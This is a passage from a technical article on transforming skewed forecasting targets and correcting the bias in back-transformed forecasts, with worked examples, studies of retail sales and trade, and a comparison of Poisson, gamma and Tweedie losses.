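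One spike inflates the standard deviation much less in a two-year window than it does here. Uniejewski and colleagues tried both ways of scaling, and both remain in use. If more than half of the values in the window are identical, the MAD is zero and the division fails. This happens with the ten days of sales in the previous section, nine of them at 10, and with the country-level conflict data. These targets need another scale, such as the MAD of the positive values or a fixed number chosen in advance.

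### Transforming by rank

The normal-quantile transformation, which electricity forecasters also call the normal probability integral transform, uses only the ranks of the values. It takes the share of the training window at or below each price, then finds the point of a standard normal distribution with the same share below it:

z = Φ⁻¹(F̂(y)),

where F̂ is the empirical distribution of the window and Φ is the normal distribution function. The highest price has a share of 1, which corresponds to infinity, so in practice the forecaster divides ranks by slightly more than the number of observations. In a window of 730 prices, the highest then becomes about 3.0 and the next highest about 2.8, whether the record price was 200 or 2,000. Unlike the logarithm, this transformation caps the influence of a spike. Uniejewski and colleagues also replaced the normal distribution by a Student-t distribution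 with eight degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails and would put the highest price at about 4.3.

In histograms of German and Austrian prices, the inverse hyperbolic sine kept the original shape and pulled the spikes towards the centre. The normal-quantile transformation made the histogram look normal, as it must for any target without ties. It guarantees this only for the pooled prices, so the residuals can still be skewed.

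*Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (2024) applies the normal-quantile transformation to the prices and to every other input series, then uses its inverse, F̂⁻¹(Φ(z)), to return the forecasts to original units. This inverse can't produce a price above the highest one in the training window, which matters mainly when prices keep setting records, as they did in 2022. Forecasts made with the inverse hyperbolic sine have no such limit.

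Uniejewski and colleagues also tested functions with fixed bounds. The simplest clips prices to within three scale units of the centre, so the model can never forecast a larger deviation. The logistic function squeezes all prices into the range from 0 to 1. Its inverse grows without limit near the ends of that range, so they restricted the transformed forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which keeps every price forecast within 6.9 scale units of the centre.

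### Transformations inside neural forecasters

Many neural forecasters use reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which subtracts the mean of each window of recent history, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the output. This puts series with different levels on a common scale. But shifting and rescaling don't change the skewness or the heaviness of the tails, so a spike is still as many standard deviations from the mean as before.

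Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, replace this step with a version of the inverse hyperbolic sine:

z = ε + δ asinh((x − λ)/ξ).

λ is the median of the recent history and ξ is its MAD. Zhang and Xiao describe δ as controlling the tails and ε as controlling the skewness. Within a given history, however, δ only multiplies the transformed values and ε only shifts them. By the argument Zhang and Xiao make against RevIN, neither can change the skewness of the data that enters the network. The inverse hyperbolic sine makes that change. δ and ε do affect the forecast, because the inverse is λ + ξ sinh((z − ε)/δ). When δ is small, a modest change in the network's output becomes a large change in the forecast.

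Zhang and Xiao first trained δ and ε together with the network's weights. Within a few passes through the data, the two parameters drifted to values at which the method behaved like RevIN. They argue that the network can adjust its weights to compensate for almost any smooth reshaping of its input, so the training loss is a poor guide to which shape to choose. They therefore estimated δ and ε from the quantiles of the training data, refined them by a search on validation data and kept them fixed while training the network. The chosen values differed between networks. For two of the six, including a simple linear one, δ often ended at or near the lowest value allowed.

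In tests on exchange rates and readings from electricity transformers, NoRIN had a lower squared error than RevIN in 83 of 90 combinations of network, dataset and forecast horizon. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because Zhang and Xiao tuned δ and ε separately for every combination, and RevIN has no such parameters. The test series are also much less extreme than sales with promotions or deaths in conflict. For any stretch of history that is mostly zeros, the MAD would be zero.

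### Zeros and the offset

The log of zero is undefined, so a single day without sales makes it impossible to fit a model to the logs. If such days are dropped, the model describes only days when something sold, so its forecasts are too high for a product that often sells nothing. The usual remedy is to add an offset a to sales y and model log(y + a), most often with a = 1.

Adding an offset makes it possible to take logarithms of data with zeros, but it doesn't spread the zeros out. Any function maps equal values to equal values, so the 86.7% of country-months without conflict deaths still share a single value after every transformation described here, and no transformation can make such a target normal. The normal-quantile transformation would put them all at about 1.1.

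The offset also makes the logarithm less effective at equalising spread when sales are low. For three products with Poisson sales averaging 0.1, 1 and 100 units a day, the standard deviation of log(y + 1) is 0.21, 0.49 and 0.10. The spread is largest for the middle product, whose sales vary between zero and a few units.

Bosse and colleagues describe the choice of the offset a as a trade-off. With a small offset, log(y + a) stays close to log(y), so differences between forecasts can be read as relative errors, but values near zero get too much weight. A larger offset reduces that weight. If a is much larger than every target value, log(y + a) is almost linear in y and has practically no effect.

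Their rule of thumb is that log(y + a) differs little from log y once y exceeds 5a, and that the difference is negligible above 50a. The difference is log(1 + a/y), which is 0.18 at y = 5a and 0.02 at y = 50a. With a = 1, the transform is therefore close to a true log for sales of 5 or more, and practically identical to it for sales of 50 or more.

The rule applies only to the positive values, not to the distance between them and zero. With a = 1, zero is 6.9 away from 1,000 in logs, or about ten doublings. With a = 0.01, it is 11.5 away, or nearly 17 doublings. The distance from 1,000 to 2,000 is 0.69 in both cases. When a target mixes zeros with large values, the offset largely determines how much the difference between zero and positive values affects the model's fit.

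### Units, and what a result on treatment effects means for forecasts

With strictly positive data, the units don't matter. Converting dollars to cents adds log 100 to every logarithm, the model's intercept absorbs the change, and the forecast in original units stays the same. This is no longer true once there is an offset. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, point out that

log(1 + ky) = log k + log(1/k + y),

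so multiplying the target by k has the same effect as changing the offset from 1 to 1/k. A forecaster who records revenue in cents and uses log(y + 1) has, in effect, chosen an offset of one cent.

Economists often estimate treatment effects, such as the effect of a training programme on earnings, using log(1 + y) or asinh(y) in place of the outcome y, and read the result as a percentage. Chen and Roth prove that if the treatment changes how many people have an outcome of zero, changing the units of y can make the estimated effect any size. Multiplying y by a large number k changes the estimate by approximately log k times the treatment's effect on the share of people with a positive outcome.

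They checked this on ten articles from the *American Economic Review* that used asinh(y), by multiplying each outcome by 100. In five of the ten, the estimate changed by more than 100%. One estimate rose from 0.201 to 0.453, an increase of 0.252. The treatment in that article raised the share of positive outcomes by 0.055, so the approximation predicts an increase of log 100 × 0.055, or 0.253.

Forecasters don't usually estimate treatment effects, but Chen and Roth show that an ordinary regression coefficient depends on the units in the same way whenever its feature helps to predict whether the target is zero. For example, suppose a shop takes either nothing or $10 a day. If it takes nothing on half of its ordinary days and on 20% of its promotion days, its mean daily takings are $5 on ordinary days and $8 on promotion days. The table shows the forecasts from a least-squares fit to log(y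 + 1) with a promotion indicator, after converting them back to dollars and subtracting the offset.

| Unit of revenue | Offset in dollars | Promotion coefficient | Forecast, ordinary day | Forecast, promotion day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 0.01 | 2.07 | $0.31 | $2.50 |
| Dollars | 1 | 0.72 | $2.32 | $5.81 |
| Hundreds of dollars | 100 | 0.03 | $4.88 | $7.92 |

Someone who read the coefficients as percentages would conclude that promotions raise revenue by about 700%, 105% or 3%, depending on the unit, while the true increase in the mean is 60%. The forecasts also depend on the unit, and the forecast for an ordinary day varies by a factor of 16.

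Unlike the coefficient, the forecasts in this example stay between zero and the ordinary mean whatever units are used. As the offset shrinks towards zero, each forecast falls towards the geometric mean (the exponential of the average logarithm), which is zero for any group of days that includes a zero. As the offset grows, each forecast rises towards the ordinary mean.

A forecaster eventually sees the actual revenue, and so can compare several offsets on past data and keep the one with the lowest error in dollars. An economist estimating a treatment effect can't do this, because the true effect is unknown and the data can't show which unit gives the right answer. Chen and Roth's result is therefore more a warning against accepting a = 1 by default, and against interpreting the coefficients, than a reason to avoid offsets altogether. The comparison does need a score in original units, because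 the offset affects a score computed in logs and can change the ranking of the competing models.

Standardising by the median and the MAD removes the dependence on units, because converting dollars to cents multiplies y, m and s by the same number. The choice of offset remains, but the scale s now sets its size. In the mirror-log with c = 1/3, for example, the offset is three scale units. Whether that is the right distance from the median to start compressing prices is still an empirical question.

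How to handle zeros also depends on why they occur. For a product that sells one unit every few days, a zero is the low end of ordinary variation, and a moderate offset is a reasonable compromise. In the conflict data, a zero usually means that a country is at peace, which is a different situation from a war with few deaths. The forecaster can then estimate the probability of a positive value and the average size of the positive values separately, and multiply the two. In the shop example, this gives 0.5 × $10 = $5 on ordinary days and 0.8 × $10 = $8 on promotion days. The method needs no offset, and the choice of unit doesn't affect the result. Real positive values vary, though, and if the forecaster fits their size in logs, the exponentiated result will again fall below their mean.

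## Turning log forecasts back into original units

Exponentiating a least-squares forecast made in logs gives the geometric mean, exp(E[log y]). For an exponentially distributed target with mean 100, the geometric mean is 56.1, below both the mean and the median of 69.3.

### Why the geometric mean falls short of the mean

Write z = log y and m = E[z]. The exponential curve bends upwards, so it never falls below any of its tangent lines, including the one at m:

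e^z ≥ e^m (1 + z − m).

Now average both sides over all possible outcomes. The average of z − m is zero, which leaves

E[y] = E[e^z] ≥ e^m.

By Jensen's inequality, exponentiating the expected value of log y gives less than the expected value of y, unless y is certain. This gap is the transformation bias, and it appears even when the log forecasts are unbiased.

Wheeler gives an example in *Transforming predicted variables in regression*. A model forecasts 5 in logs, and its error is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. In the original units, the possible outcomes are 55, 148 and 403. Their mean is 202, but exponentiating the forecast gives 148. The mean is higher because an error of +1 adds 255, while an error of −1 subtracts only 94.

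Medians need no correction when converted back. The logarithm preserves order, so half of the outcomes lie below the median on either scale, and exponentiating the median of log y gives the median of y. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the same holds for every quantile, so a prediction interval computed in logs remains valid after its endpoints are exponentiated.

The geometric mean equals the median when the logs have the same mean and median, as symmetric logs do. For the lognormal target in the first section, both are 69.3. The logs of the exponential target have a long left tail, which pulls the geometric mean below the median, while those of the Pareto target have a long right tail, which pulls it above the median, to 81.2. Forecasters often describe an exponentiated log forecast as a median, as *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026) does for neural networks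 that predict insurance payments. That is accurate only if the errors in logs are roughly symmetric.

### Daily forecasts that don't add up

Suppose a shop forecasts the exponential target for each of the next 30 days and adds up the forecasts to place a monthly order. The expected total is 3,000, but the geometric means sum to about 1,684 and the medians to about 2,079. If the days are independent, monthly sales fall below 1,684 in about one month in 400.

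Random errors partly cancel in a total, but transformation bias doesn't, because every daily forecast is too low by the same 44%. The standard deviation of sales is 100% of the mean for one day but only 18% for the 30-day total. The bias is therefore hard to notice on any single day but becomes the main source of error in the 30-day total.

The same difficulty arises when a retailer adjusts forecasts for stores and regions so that they agree with each other. MinT, a standard method for this, assumes that the forecasts are unbiased. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) derives the bias from making this adjustment on a non-linear scale, in that case for proportions, and then converting the results back.

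### Three ways to correct the mean

If log y = m + ε, where ε is an error with mean zero, then

E[y] = e^m × E[e^ε].

The corrections below differ in how they estimate the last factor.

**The normal-theory factor** assumes that ε is normal with variance σ². The exponent in E[e^ε] is then

ε − ε²/2σ² = σ²/2 − (ε − σ²)²/2σ².

The second term on the right is the exponent of another normal density, which integrates to 1, so E[e^ε] = exp(σ²/2). This factor is 1.005 when σ is 0.1, 1.13 when σ is 0.5, 1.65 when σ is 1 and 7.4 when σ is 2. Wheeler simulated 10,000 house prices with normal log errors and σ = 1. The prices averaged 7.5 million and the uncorrected forecasts averaged 4.6 million, a ratio of about 1.65.

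For the exponential target, σ² is 1.64 and the factor is 2.28, which raises the forecast from 56.1 (44% too low) to 127.8 (28% too high). The correction overshoots because most of the variance of the logs comes from very small values, while the formula assumes that large values contribute just as much.

**The Taylor adjustment** works for any back-transformation f. In *The forecast mean after back-transformation*, a post on the blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman expands f around the mean μ of the transformed forecast:

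E[f(z)] ≈ f(μ) + ½σ² f″(μ).

For logs, the second-order Taylor approximation of the mean is e^μ(1 + σ²/2), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance on the log scale. The factor 1 + σ²/2 is the first two terms of the expansion of e^(σ²/2), the correction for normally distributed logs. The two factors are close when σ is small, but at σ = 2 the Taylor factor is 3 instead of 7.4. For a square-root transformation, the Taylor formula is exact for any distribution, because the back-transformation is quadratic and has no higher-order terms.

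Both formulas use the variance of the forecast error at the horizon being forecast. The Hyndsight post calculates it by dividing the width of the 95% prediction interval on the transformed scale by 3.92 and squaring the result. If log sales follow a random walk, this variance grows in proportion to the horizon, so a correction calculated from one-day-ahead errors will be too small for a forecast a month ahead.

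**The smearing factor**, which Duan (1983) proposed, makes no assumption about the shape of the errors:

1. Calculate the residuals of the fit in logs, ε̂ᵢ = log yᵢ − ẑᵢ, where ẑᵢ is the fitted value.
2. Exponentiate each residual and average the results.
3. Multiply the exponentiated forecast by that average.

With ample data from the exponential target, the exponentiated residuals average 1.78, and multiplying the back-transformed forecast of 56.1 by this factor recovers the mean of 100. Duan describes smearing as a way to guard against a wrong assumption about the distribution with little loss of statistical efficiency. An example with medical expenditures shows that smearing can outperform the parametric corrections even when their assumption nearly holds.

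The table compares the corrections on the three targets from the first section, all with a true mean of 100, when there is enough data to estimate every quantity exactly.

| Forecast of the mean | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.1 | 69.3 | 81.2 |
| Normal-theory factor | 127.8 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Taylor adjustment | 102.3 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| Smearing factor | 100 | 100 | 100 |

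The Taylor adjustment does well on the exponential target only by luck, because the terms it leaves out happen to cancel almost completely.

Retransformed predictions can be too high when the sample is small. In *Statistical models for the analysis of skewed healthcare cost data*, Malehi, Pourmotahari and Angali (2015) simulated exponential costs whose mean depended on one feature, and fitted a regression to the log costs. The retransformed predictions were too high by 16% of the mean with 25 observations, 8% with 50 and 4% with 100.

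For log(y + a), the forecaster multiplies the exponentiated forecast by the smearing factor, then subtracts the offset a. A single multiplier is not enough for other transformations, so the forecaster adds each residual to the transformed forecast, applies the inverse transformation to each sum and averages the results. With the inverse hyperbolic sine and symmetric residuals, this correction moves forecasts away from the centre. Without it, forecasts of high electricity prices are too low and forecasts of deeply negative prices are not negative enough.

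Software packages differ in their default back-transformation. O'Hara-Wild, in *Forecasting with transformations*, says that the R package fable applies the Taylor adjustment automatically and reports means. Wheeler warns that a standard tool in the Python library scikit-learn applies only the inverse function. When σ is 1, the same model fitted to the same logs can therefore give forecasts that differ by 50%, depending on the software.

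### When the spread changes with the level

Applying a single correction factor to every forecast assumes that the errors in logs have the same distribution every day. Suppose they are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on quiet days and 1.5 on busy ones, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The right factors are 1.13 and 3.08, but smearing over all residuals gives a factor that converges to their average, 2.11, as the data grow. That factor makes forecasts 86% too high on quiet days and 32% too low on busy ones. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) makes the same point about predicting squared errors through their logs.

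Health economists met this problem early because medical costs are skewed and their spread differs between patients. Mullahy's *Much Ado About Two* described conditions under which a correction that assumes constant spread gives inconsistent estimates of mean outcomes. The usual remedy is to calculate a separate correction factor for each group. *Health Care Charges Associated With Physical Inactivity, Overweight, and Obesity* used different smearing factors by sex, chronic disease and smoking status because the spread of the log residuals varied. *Random intercept and linear mixed models including heteroscedasticity in a logarithmic scale* derives a separate factor for each cluster of observations.

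A regression tree can, in effect, apply a separate smearing factor in each leaf, estimated from that leaf's observations. It chooses its splits in logs, where spikes distort them less, and then forecasts the ordinary average of the raw values in each leaf. In the earlier example of a leaf with 19 days at 10 and one at 1,000, this raises the forecast from 12.6 back to 59.5.

### When a few residuals dominate

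Smaller groups leave fewer residuals for estimating each smearing factor, and exponentiating gives the largest residuals much more weight. In the ten-day example from the second section, with nine days at 10 and one at 1,000, fitting on the log scale gave a forecast of 15.8. The smearing factor is 6.88, and the spike accounts for 92% of it. The corrected forecast is 15.8 × 6.88 = 109, the ordinary average that taking logs was meant to avoid. If the spike is 10,000, the factor rises to 50.6 and the corrected forecast to 1,009.

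Smearing therefore undoes the log transformation completely when the model is just a constant, but only partly in a regression. The regression coefficients still come from the fit in logs, so a spike on one Tuesday has little effect on the pattern across the week. However, the spike still raises the common smearing factor, which raises the forecast for every day.

The normal-theory factor is less sensitive to a single extreme value. In the ten-day example it is about 2.6, which gives a forecast of 41. That forecast is more stable, but it is far below the true mean of 109 if spikes occur one day in ten.

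If the logs are normal, smearing loses more precision relative to the normal-theory factor as σ grows. With 1,000 observations and a constant fit, the standard error of the corrected forecast is about 4% for both methods when σ is 1. When σ is 2, it is 23% with smearing and 11% with the normal-theory factor. Smearing therefore protects against non-normal logs with little loss of precision when the target is moderately skewed, but the loss is large when the target is very skewed.

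A flexible model such as a neural network can fit its training data so closely that its residuals there are much smaller than its errors on new data. A factor calculated from those residuals is then too small, so *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* calculates it from a separate validation set. The paper suggests, without testing this, that different periods might need different factors.

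### Amazon's device sales

More describes in detail the transformation bias in a working forecasting system. The evaluation adds up each item's daily forecasts over 6, 12 or 24 weeks before comparing them with actual sales, so it is sensitive to any shortfall that accumulates from day to day. For confidentiality, most results are reported as multiples of the error or bias of a linear regression for one benchmark product line.

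Boosted trees, boosted linear models, random forests, linear regression, neural networks and a time-series model with external inputs all under-forecast after back-transformation. For one product line, the random forest's bias was −0.88 at 6 weeks, −1.42 at 12 and −1.50 at 24. To find the cause, More compared fitted values with actual sales in the training data. The residuals averaged close to zero in logs, but the same fitted values fell well below actual sales once exponentiated.

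Fitting the models directly to sales by squared error removed the transformation but usually made the forecasts worse. Across two boosted models, two product lines and three horizons, the error was higher than with logs in 10 of 12 comparisons, equal in one and lower in one. The boosted trees now over-forecast, and for one product line their error at 24 weeks was 1.82, against 0.53 with logs. So More kept the logs and looked for ways to correct the bias.

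**Sample weights.** The first method gives days with high sales more weight in the squared error in logs. This raises the forecasts of log sales and so offsets the shortfall after exponentiating. For the weights, More tried the log of sales, their square root and sales themselves, stopping when the error began to rise. On one product line, the log of sales worked best for the linear model, cutting its 12-week error from 0.94 to 0.68, and sales themselves worked best for the trees, cutting their error from 0.58 to 0.46.

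Square-root weights, the main setting in production, have a theoretical justification that More doesn't mention. If the target is lognormal, weighting by yᵏ moves the fitted mean of the logs from μ to μ + kσ². With k = ½ this is μ + σ²/2, exactly the normal-theory correction, and a flexible model would apply it with the right σ for each kind of day. On the other two targets, square-root weights give forecasts of 103.7 for the exponential and 97.0 for the Pareto, both close to the mean of 100. Weighting by sales makes the forecasts too high on all three targets, between 140 and 153. More's trees still under-forecast slightly with sales weights, so something besides the transformation was probably lowering their forecasts.

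Smearing multiplies all of a model's forecasts by the same factor. For one product line, that factor was 1.27 for the linear model and 1.07 for the trees. The normal-theory factors were almost the same, 1.29 and 1.07, because the log residuals were close to normal. Applying the smearing factor cut the bias by about half. The remaining bias was concentrated among the highest sales. Smearing gives every item-day equal weight, whereas the total shortfall in units depends mostly on the best-selling items on the busiest days.

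**Factors by forecast size.** Next, More grouped the forecasts into bands two log units wide and, for each band, divided average actual sales by the average uncorrected forecast. The table shows the bands in units instead of logs.

| Uncorrected forecast (units a day) | Factor, boosted linear model | Factor, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.503 | 1.015 |
| 7 to 55 | 1.142 | 1.093 |
| 55 to 403 | 1.493 | 1.099 |
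| 403 to 2,981 | 2.112 | 1.351 |
| 2,981 or more | 2.527 | 1.687 |

The correction factors mostly rise with the forecast, so a single factor corrects large forecasts too little. They are larger for the linear model in every band. A poorer fit leaves more variance in the logs, which increases the transformation bias. The factors for each band also correct for any other systematic error, such as a straight line that rises too slowly towards the peaks.

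On new data from a different product line, these corrections reduced the trees' 12-week error from 39% to 25%, a fall of 36%. More calls this a 56% improvement because the fall is divided by the final error instead of the starting one. The trees' 12-week bias shrank from −1.79 to −0.21.

The method did much worse on the product line whose factors appear in the table. The linear model's error rose from 0.48 to 0.72 at 12 weeks and from 0.39 to 1.39 at 24 weeks. According to More, some bands may have held too few observations. The uncorrected model was also already over-forecasting at 24 weeks, and multiplying its forecasts by factors of up to 2.5 raised the bias from 1.08 to 4.83. Correcting for transformation bias helps only if other errors, such as a misjudged trend, aren't already cancelling it.

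**Tweedie loss.** The last method avoids the transformation by fitting sales directly with a Tweedie loss, which suits non-negative, right-skewed data and aims at the mean. More compared it with the other approaches using boosted trees with the same features and settings, on forecasts from June 2020 to February 2021. For one product line, the 12-week errors were:

| Fitting method | Error at 12 weeks |
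|---|---|
| Sales, squared error | 1.22 |
| Sales, smoothed absolute error | 0.98 |
| Logs, no correction | 0.79 |
| Logs, square-root weights | 0.63 |
| Sales, Tweedie loss (best setting) | 0.55 |

At 24 weeks, the weighted log model had the lowest error, 0.12, against 0.17 for the best Tweedie setting. Across the product lines, Tweedie loss beat the weighted log model in a few regions and was comparable in many others. More concludes that Tweedie loss is a strong alternative to transforming the target, but the comparison somewhat favours it, since More tried five settings of its variance parameter and chose the best on the same backtests. Both approaches clearly beat uncorrected logs on most product lines, so a forecaster who already has a log model may gain more from correcting it than from replacing it.

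### When no correction is wanted

The corrections all estimate the mean, but some users need a different number. If the score is absolute error, the best forecast is the median, and the exponentiated forecast is already right when the log errors are symmetric. When they aren't, the forecaster can multiply by the exponential of the median log residual instead of the smearing factor. For the exponential target, this multiplier is 1.23, which turns 56.1 into 69.3. If the score is squared log error, the geometric mean is the best forecast, and any correction makes the expected score worse.

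A shop that wants to run out on only one day in ten needs the 90th percentile of demand. It can add the 90th percentile of the log residuals to the log forecast and exponentiate the sum, which gives 230 for the exponential target. Multiplying 230 by a correction factor meant for the mean would be a mistake.

Even when the goal is to forecast the mean, estimation error can make the correction reduce accuracy. In *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010) simulated three related economic series, with 100 observations each and 10,000 repetitions. They forecast up to 16 periods ahead, with and without the normal-theory correction factor. For a series that fluctuated around a fixed level, the factor did not improve accuracy at any horizon. For series that drifted without limit, the uncorrected forecasts generally had lower root mean squared error,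 and their advantage grew with the horizon, although the factor helped slightly at short horizons for one of these series.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let σ² be the variance of log y around its true mean, and let v be the variance of the error in estimating that mean. If both errors are normal and independent, the multiplier with the lowest expected squared error is

exp((σ² − 3v)/2).

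With no estimation error, the best multiplier is the normal-theory factor, exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the log residuals. Once v, the variance of the estimation error in the log forecast, exceeds a third of σ², the best multiplier is below 1, so the forecaster should shrink the exponentiated forecast instead of raising it. After exponentiation, an upward error in the log forecast becomes larger than a downward error of the same size, and a multiplier above 1 enlarges it further.

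Bårdsen and Lütkepohl also re-examined US investment and national product from 1947 to 1988, for which Ariño and Franses had reported sizeable gains from the correction. The earlier study made one forecast for each of 29 horizons and averaged the errors across horizons. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl instead forecast from many starting dates and found that corrected and uncorrected forecasts had similar errors at short horizons, while uncorrected forecasts generally did better at long ones. Haywood, in *On log-transformations, vector autoregressions and empirical evidence*, likewise found that earlier claims of gains from bias correction on a pair of US series were not well founded.

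These results apply to series with small errors in logs. In the simulations, the one-step variance was at most 0.05, which implies a correction factor of at most about 1.025, so there was little bias to remove. The factors of 1.1 to 2.5 in More's linear model, estimated from two to three years of daily sales of many items, correct a much larger bias. Forecasters who want the mean of spiky sales can usually expect the correction to be worthwhile.

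Estimation error can also bias forecasts of quantiles, which in theory need no correction. *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Snow-Fed Basins through Agentic Discovery* (2026) describes a system that estimates quantiles of river flow in logs. Exponentiating these estimates turns their random errors into an upward bias, so the system subtracts a small amount from them first. This lowered the average quantile loss by 2.0% for single months and 3.1% for the total flow from April to July.

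### When there is no finite mean to aim for

The normal-theory factor treats σ as known. A Bayesian forecaster who estimates σ from the data and accounts for the uncertainty usually ends up with a Student-t distribution for z = log y instead of a normal one. The mean of y, E[e^z], is then infinite for any scale and any finite degrees of freedom, because the tails of the t density shrink like a power of z while e^z grows exponentially.

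West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, points out that log-t distributions arise routinely when forecasters fit linear models to logs. The median is still e^m, where m is the centre of the distribution in logs, and the other quantiles are also well defined, but the mean is infinite. Any simulated sample has a finite mean, which tends to grow with the sample size, so a forecaster who estimates the mean by simulation may get a plausible number that depends on the number of draws. Expected absolute error and expected squared error are also infinite, whatever the forecast.

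Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* when they forecast the log of supermarket customers' weekly spending. They handled it by truncating the distribution to a bounded range. West suggests doing the same, or using a loss function with an upper limit.

The mean can depend heavily on the upper limit. A log-t distribution with a median of $100, a scale of 1 in logs and five degrees of freedom has a mean of about $220 when truncated at $10,000, $280 at $100,000, $390 at $1 million and nearly $1,500 at $100 million. With 30 degrees of freedom, any limit that a shop might reasonably set gives nearly the same mean, because the part of the tail that makes the integral diverge begins at about e^30 times the median. The infinite mean is therefore a practical problem mainly when the forecaster has little data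 on the spread of the logs, or when that spread changes so quickly that only recent data are informative.

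## Loss functions that suit skewed data without a transformation

A forecaster can leave the target in its own units and change the loss function, the measure of error that fitting minimises, instead of correcting a back-transformed forecast. Taking logs keeps forecasts positive, makes effects multiplicative, measures errors relative to the size of the forecast, and reduces the influence of spikes. Different loss functions preserve different advantages of logs, but none that targets the mean preserves the reduced influence of spikes.

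### A log link and a log transform

Write xβ for the sum of a model's features x, each multiplied by its coefficient β. A model with a log link sets

log E[y] = xβ,

so its forecast, exp(xβ), is the mean of y and is always positive. A least-squares fit to a log-transformed target sets

E[log y] = xβ,

and exp(xβ) is then the geometric mean.

Suppose a shop sells 50 units on every ordinary day. On promotion days it sells either 10 or 160, equally often.

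| Model | Forecast, ordinary day | Forecast, promotion day | Estimated effect of a promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log link | 50 | 85 | +70% |
| Log transform | 50 | 40 | −20% |

Each model fits the data perfectly by its own criterion, but only one predicts that promotions help. A single smearing factor doesn't correct this. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the factor is 1.56, which gives forecasts of 78 and 62.5, still in the wrong order.

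The two effects are equal if a promotion multiplies every possible outcome by the same number, because the spread relative to the mean then does not change. Here the promotion also makes sales less predictable, which lowers the geometric mean.

### Poisson, gamma and Tweedie deviances

A model with a log link still needs a loss. Squared error would do, but the best-selling products would dominate it. The usual alternatives are deviances, which measure how much less probable an outcome is under the forecast than under a perfect one, given an assumed distribution. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, derives them from a variance function V, which describes how the variance grows with the mean μ:

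d(y, μ) = 2 ∫ (y − t)/V(t) dt, integrated from μ to y.

The Tweedie family uses V(μ) = μᵖ, where p is the variance power:

- **Squared error** (p = 0): (y − μ)²
- **Poisson** (p = 1): 2[y log(y/μ) − y + μ]
- **Tweedie** (p between 1 and 2): 2[y^(2−p)/((1−p)(2−p)) − yμ^(1−p)/(1−p) + μ^(2−p)/(2−p)]
- **Gamma** (p = 2): 2[y/μ − 1 − log(y/μ)]

All four losses have the derivative −2(y − μ)/μᵖ with respect to μ. It is proportional to the error, and when p > 0 the same error has less effect at larger forecasts. The derivative averages zero when μ equals the mean of y, so they all target the mean, whatever the true distribution.

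According to *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries, any smooth score that is strictly consistent for the mean has a derivative of the same form, the error times some positive function of the forecast. The pull of a spike therefore has no upper limit with any of these losses. In the ten-day example with nine days at 10 and one at 1,000, all four losses give a fit of 109.

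The choice of deviance matters when observations of different sizes share a coefficient. Suppose product A sells 10 units on ordinary days and 30 on promotion days, while product B sells 1,000 and 1,500. A model gives each product its own level but uses one promotion multiplier for both, although the true multipliers are 3 and 1.5.

| Loss | Growth in the loss when forecast and outcome are both 100 times larger | Loss when the outcome is zero | Fitted promotion multiplier |
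|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10,000 times | μ² | 1.50 |
| Poisson | 100 times | 2μ | 1.51 |
| Tweedie, p = 1.5 | 10 times | 4√μ | 1.61 |
| Gamma | none | infinite | 2.12 |

The gamma deviance depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so both products count equally. A least-squares fit to the logs also gives 2.12. That compromise leads to a large error in units. The gamma model forecasts 1,811 units for product B's promotion days, compared with 1,506 using the Poisson deviance.

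Fitting with the gamma deviance avoids the sensitivity of logs to tiny values. In the ten-day example, replacing the spike with a day of 0.01 halved the log-scale fit to 5.0, but a gamma fit falls only to 9.0, the ordinary mean of the ten days.

### The econometric case for the Poisson deviance

Economists debated whether to take logs when estimating the gravity equation, which models trade between two countries as proportional to powers of their GDPs and of the distance between them. The standard practice was to take logs and use least squares. Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2006), in *The Log of Gravity*, objected that this gives the wrong coefficients whenever the relative spread of trade depends on the features. If the flow equals its mean times a lognormal error with mean 1 and variance σ², the average log of that error is −½ log(1 + σ²). If σ² shrinks as GDP grows, this average rises, and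 the regression attributes part of the rise to GDP.

They proposed fitting the flows themselves with a log link and the Poisson deviance, a method known as Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood. The "pseudo" acknowledges that trade flows don't follow a Poisson distribution and needn't even be whole numbers. Given enough data, the method recovers the coefficients as long as the formula for the mean is right. They solve

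Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ) xᵢ = 0,

which gives each residual the same weight. Squared error multiplies each term by μᵢ, so it relies most on the largest flows, which are usually the noisiest. The gamma deviance divides by μᵢ and relies more on small flows, which countries often measure badly. If the model has an intercept, the equation also forces the fitted values to add up to the actual total in the training data, which helps a retailer who sums daily forecasts.

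Santos Silva and Tenreyro tested the methods on simulated data with 1,000 observations, two features and true coefficients of 1, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. The table shows the average error in the first coefficient, with the standard error in parentheses. In the last column, the relative spread also depends on the second feature.

| Method | Constant variance | Variance proportional to mean | Standard deviation proportional to mean | Spread also depends on a feature |
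|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on log y | 0.39 (0.04) | 0.21 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.04) |
| Least squares on log(y + 1) | −0.40 (0.01) | −0.42 (0.02) | −0.52 (0.02) | −0.51 (0.02) |
| Log link, squared error | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.03) | 0.24 (3.07) | 0.35 (7.52) |
| Log link, Poisson | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.02) | −0.01 (0.09) | −0.01 (0.10) |
| Log link, gamma | 0.01 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.06) |

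An error of 0.39 is also serious for a forecaster, because raising the feature by one unit then multiplies the forecast by 4.0 instead of 2.7, and no constant factor can correct that.

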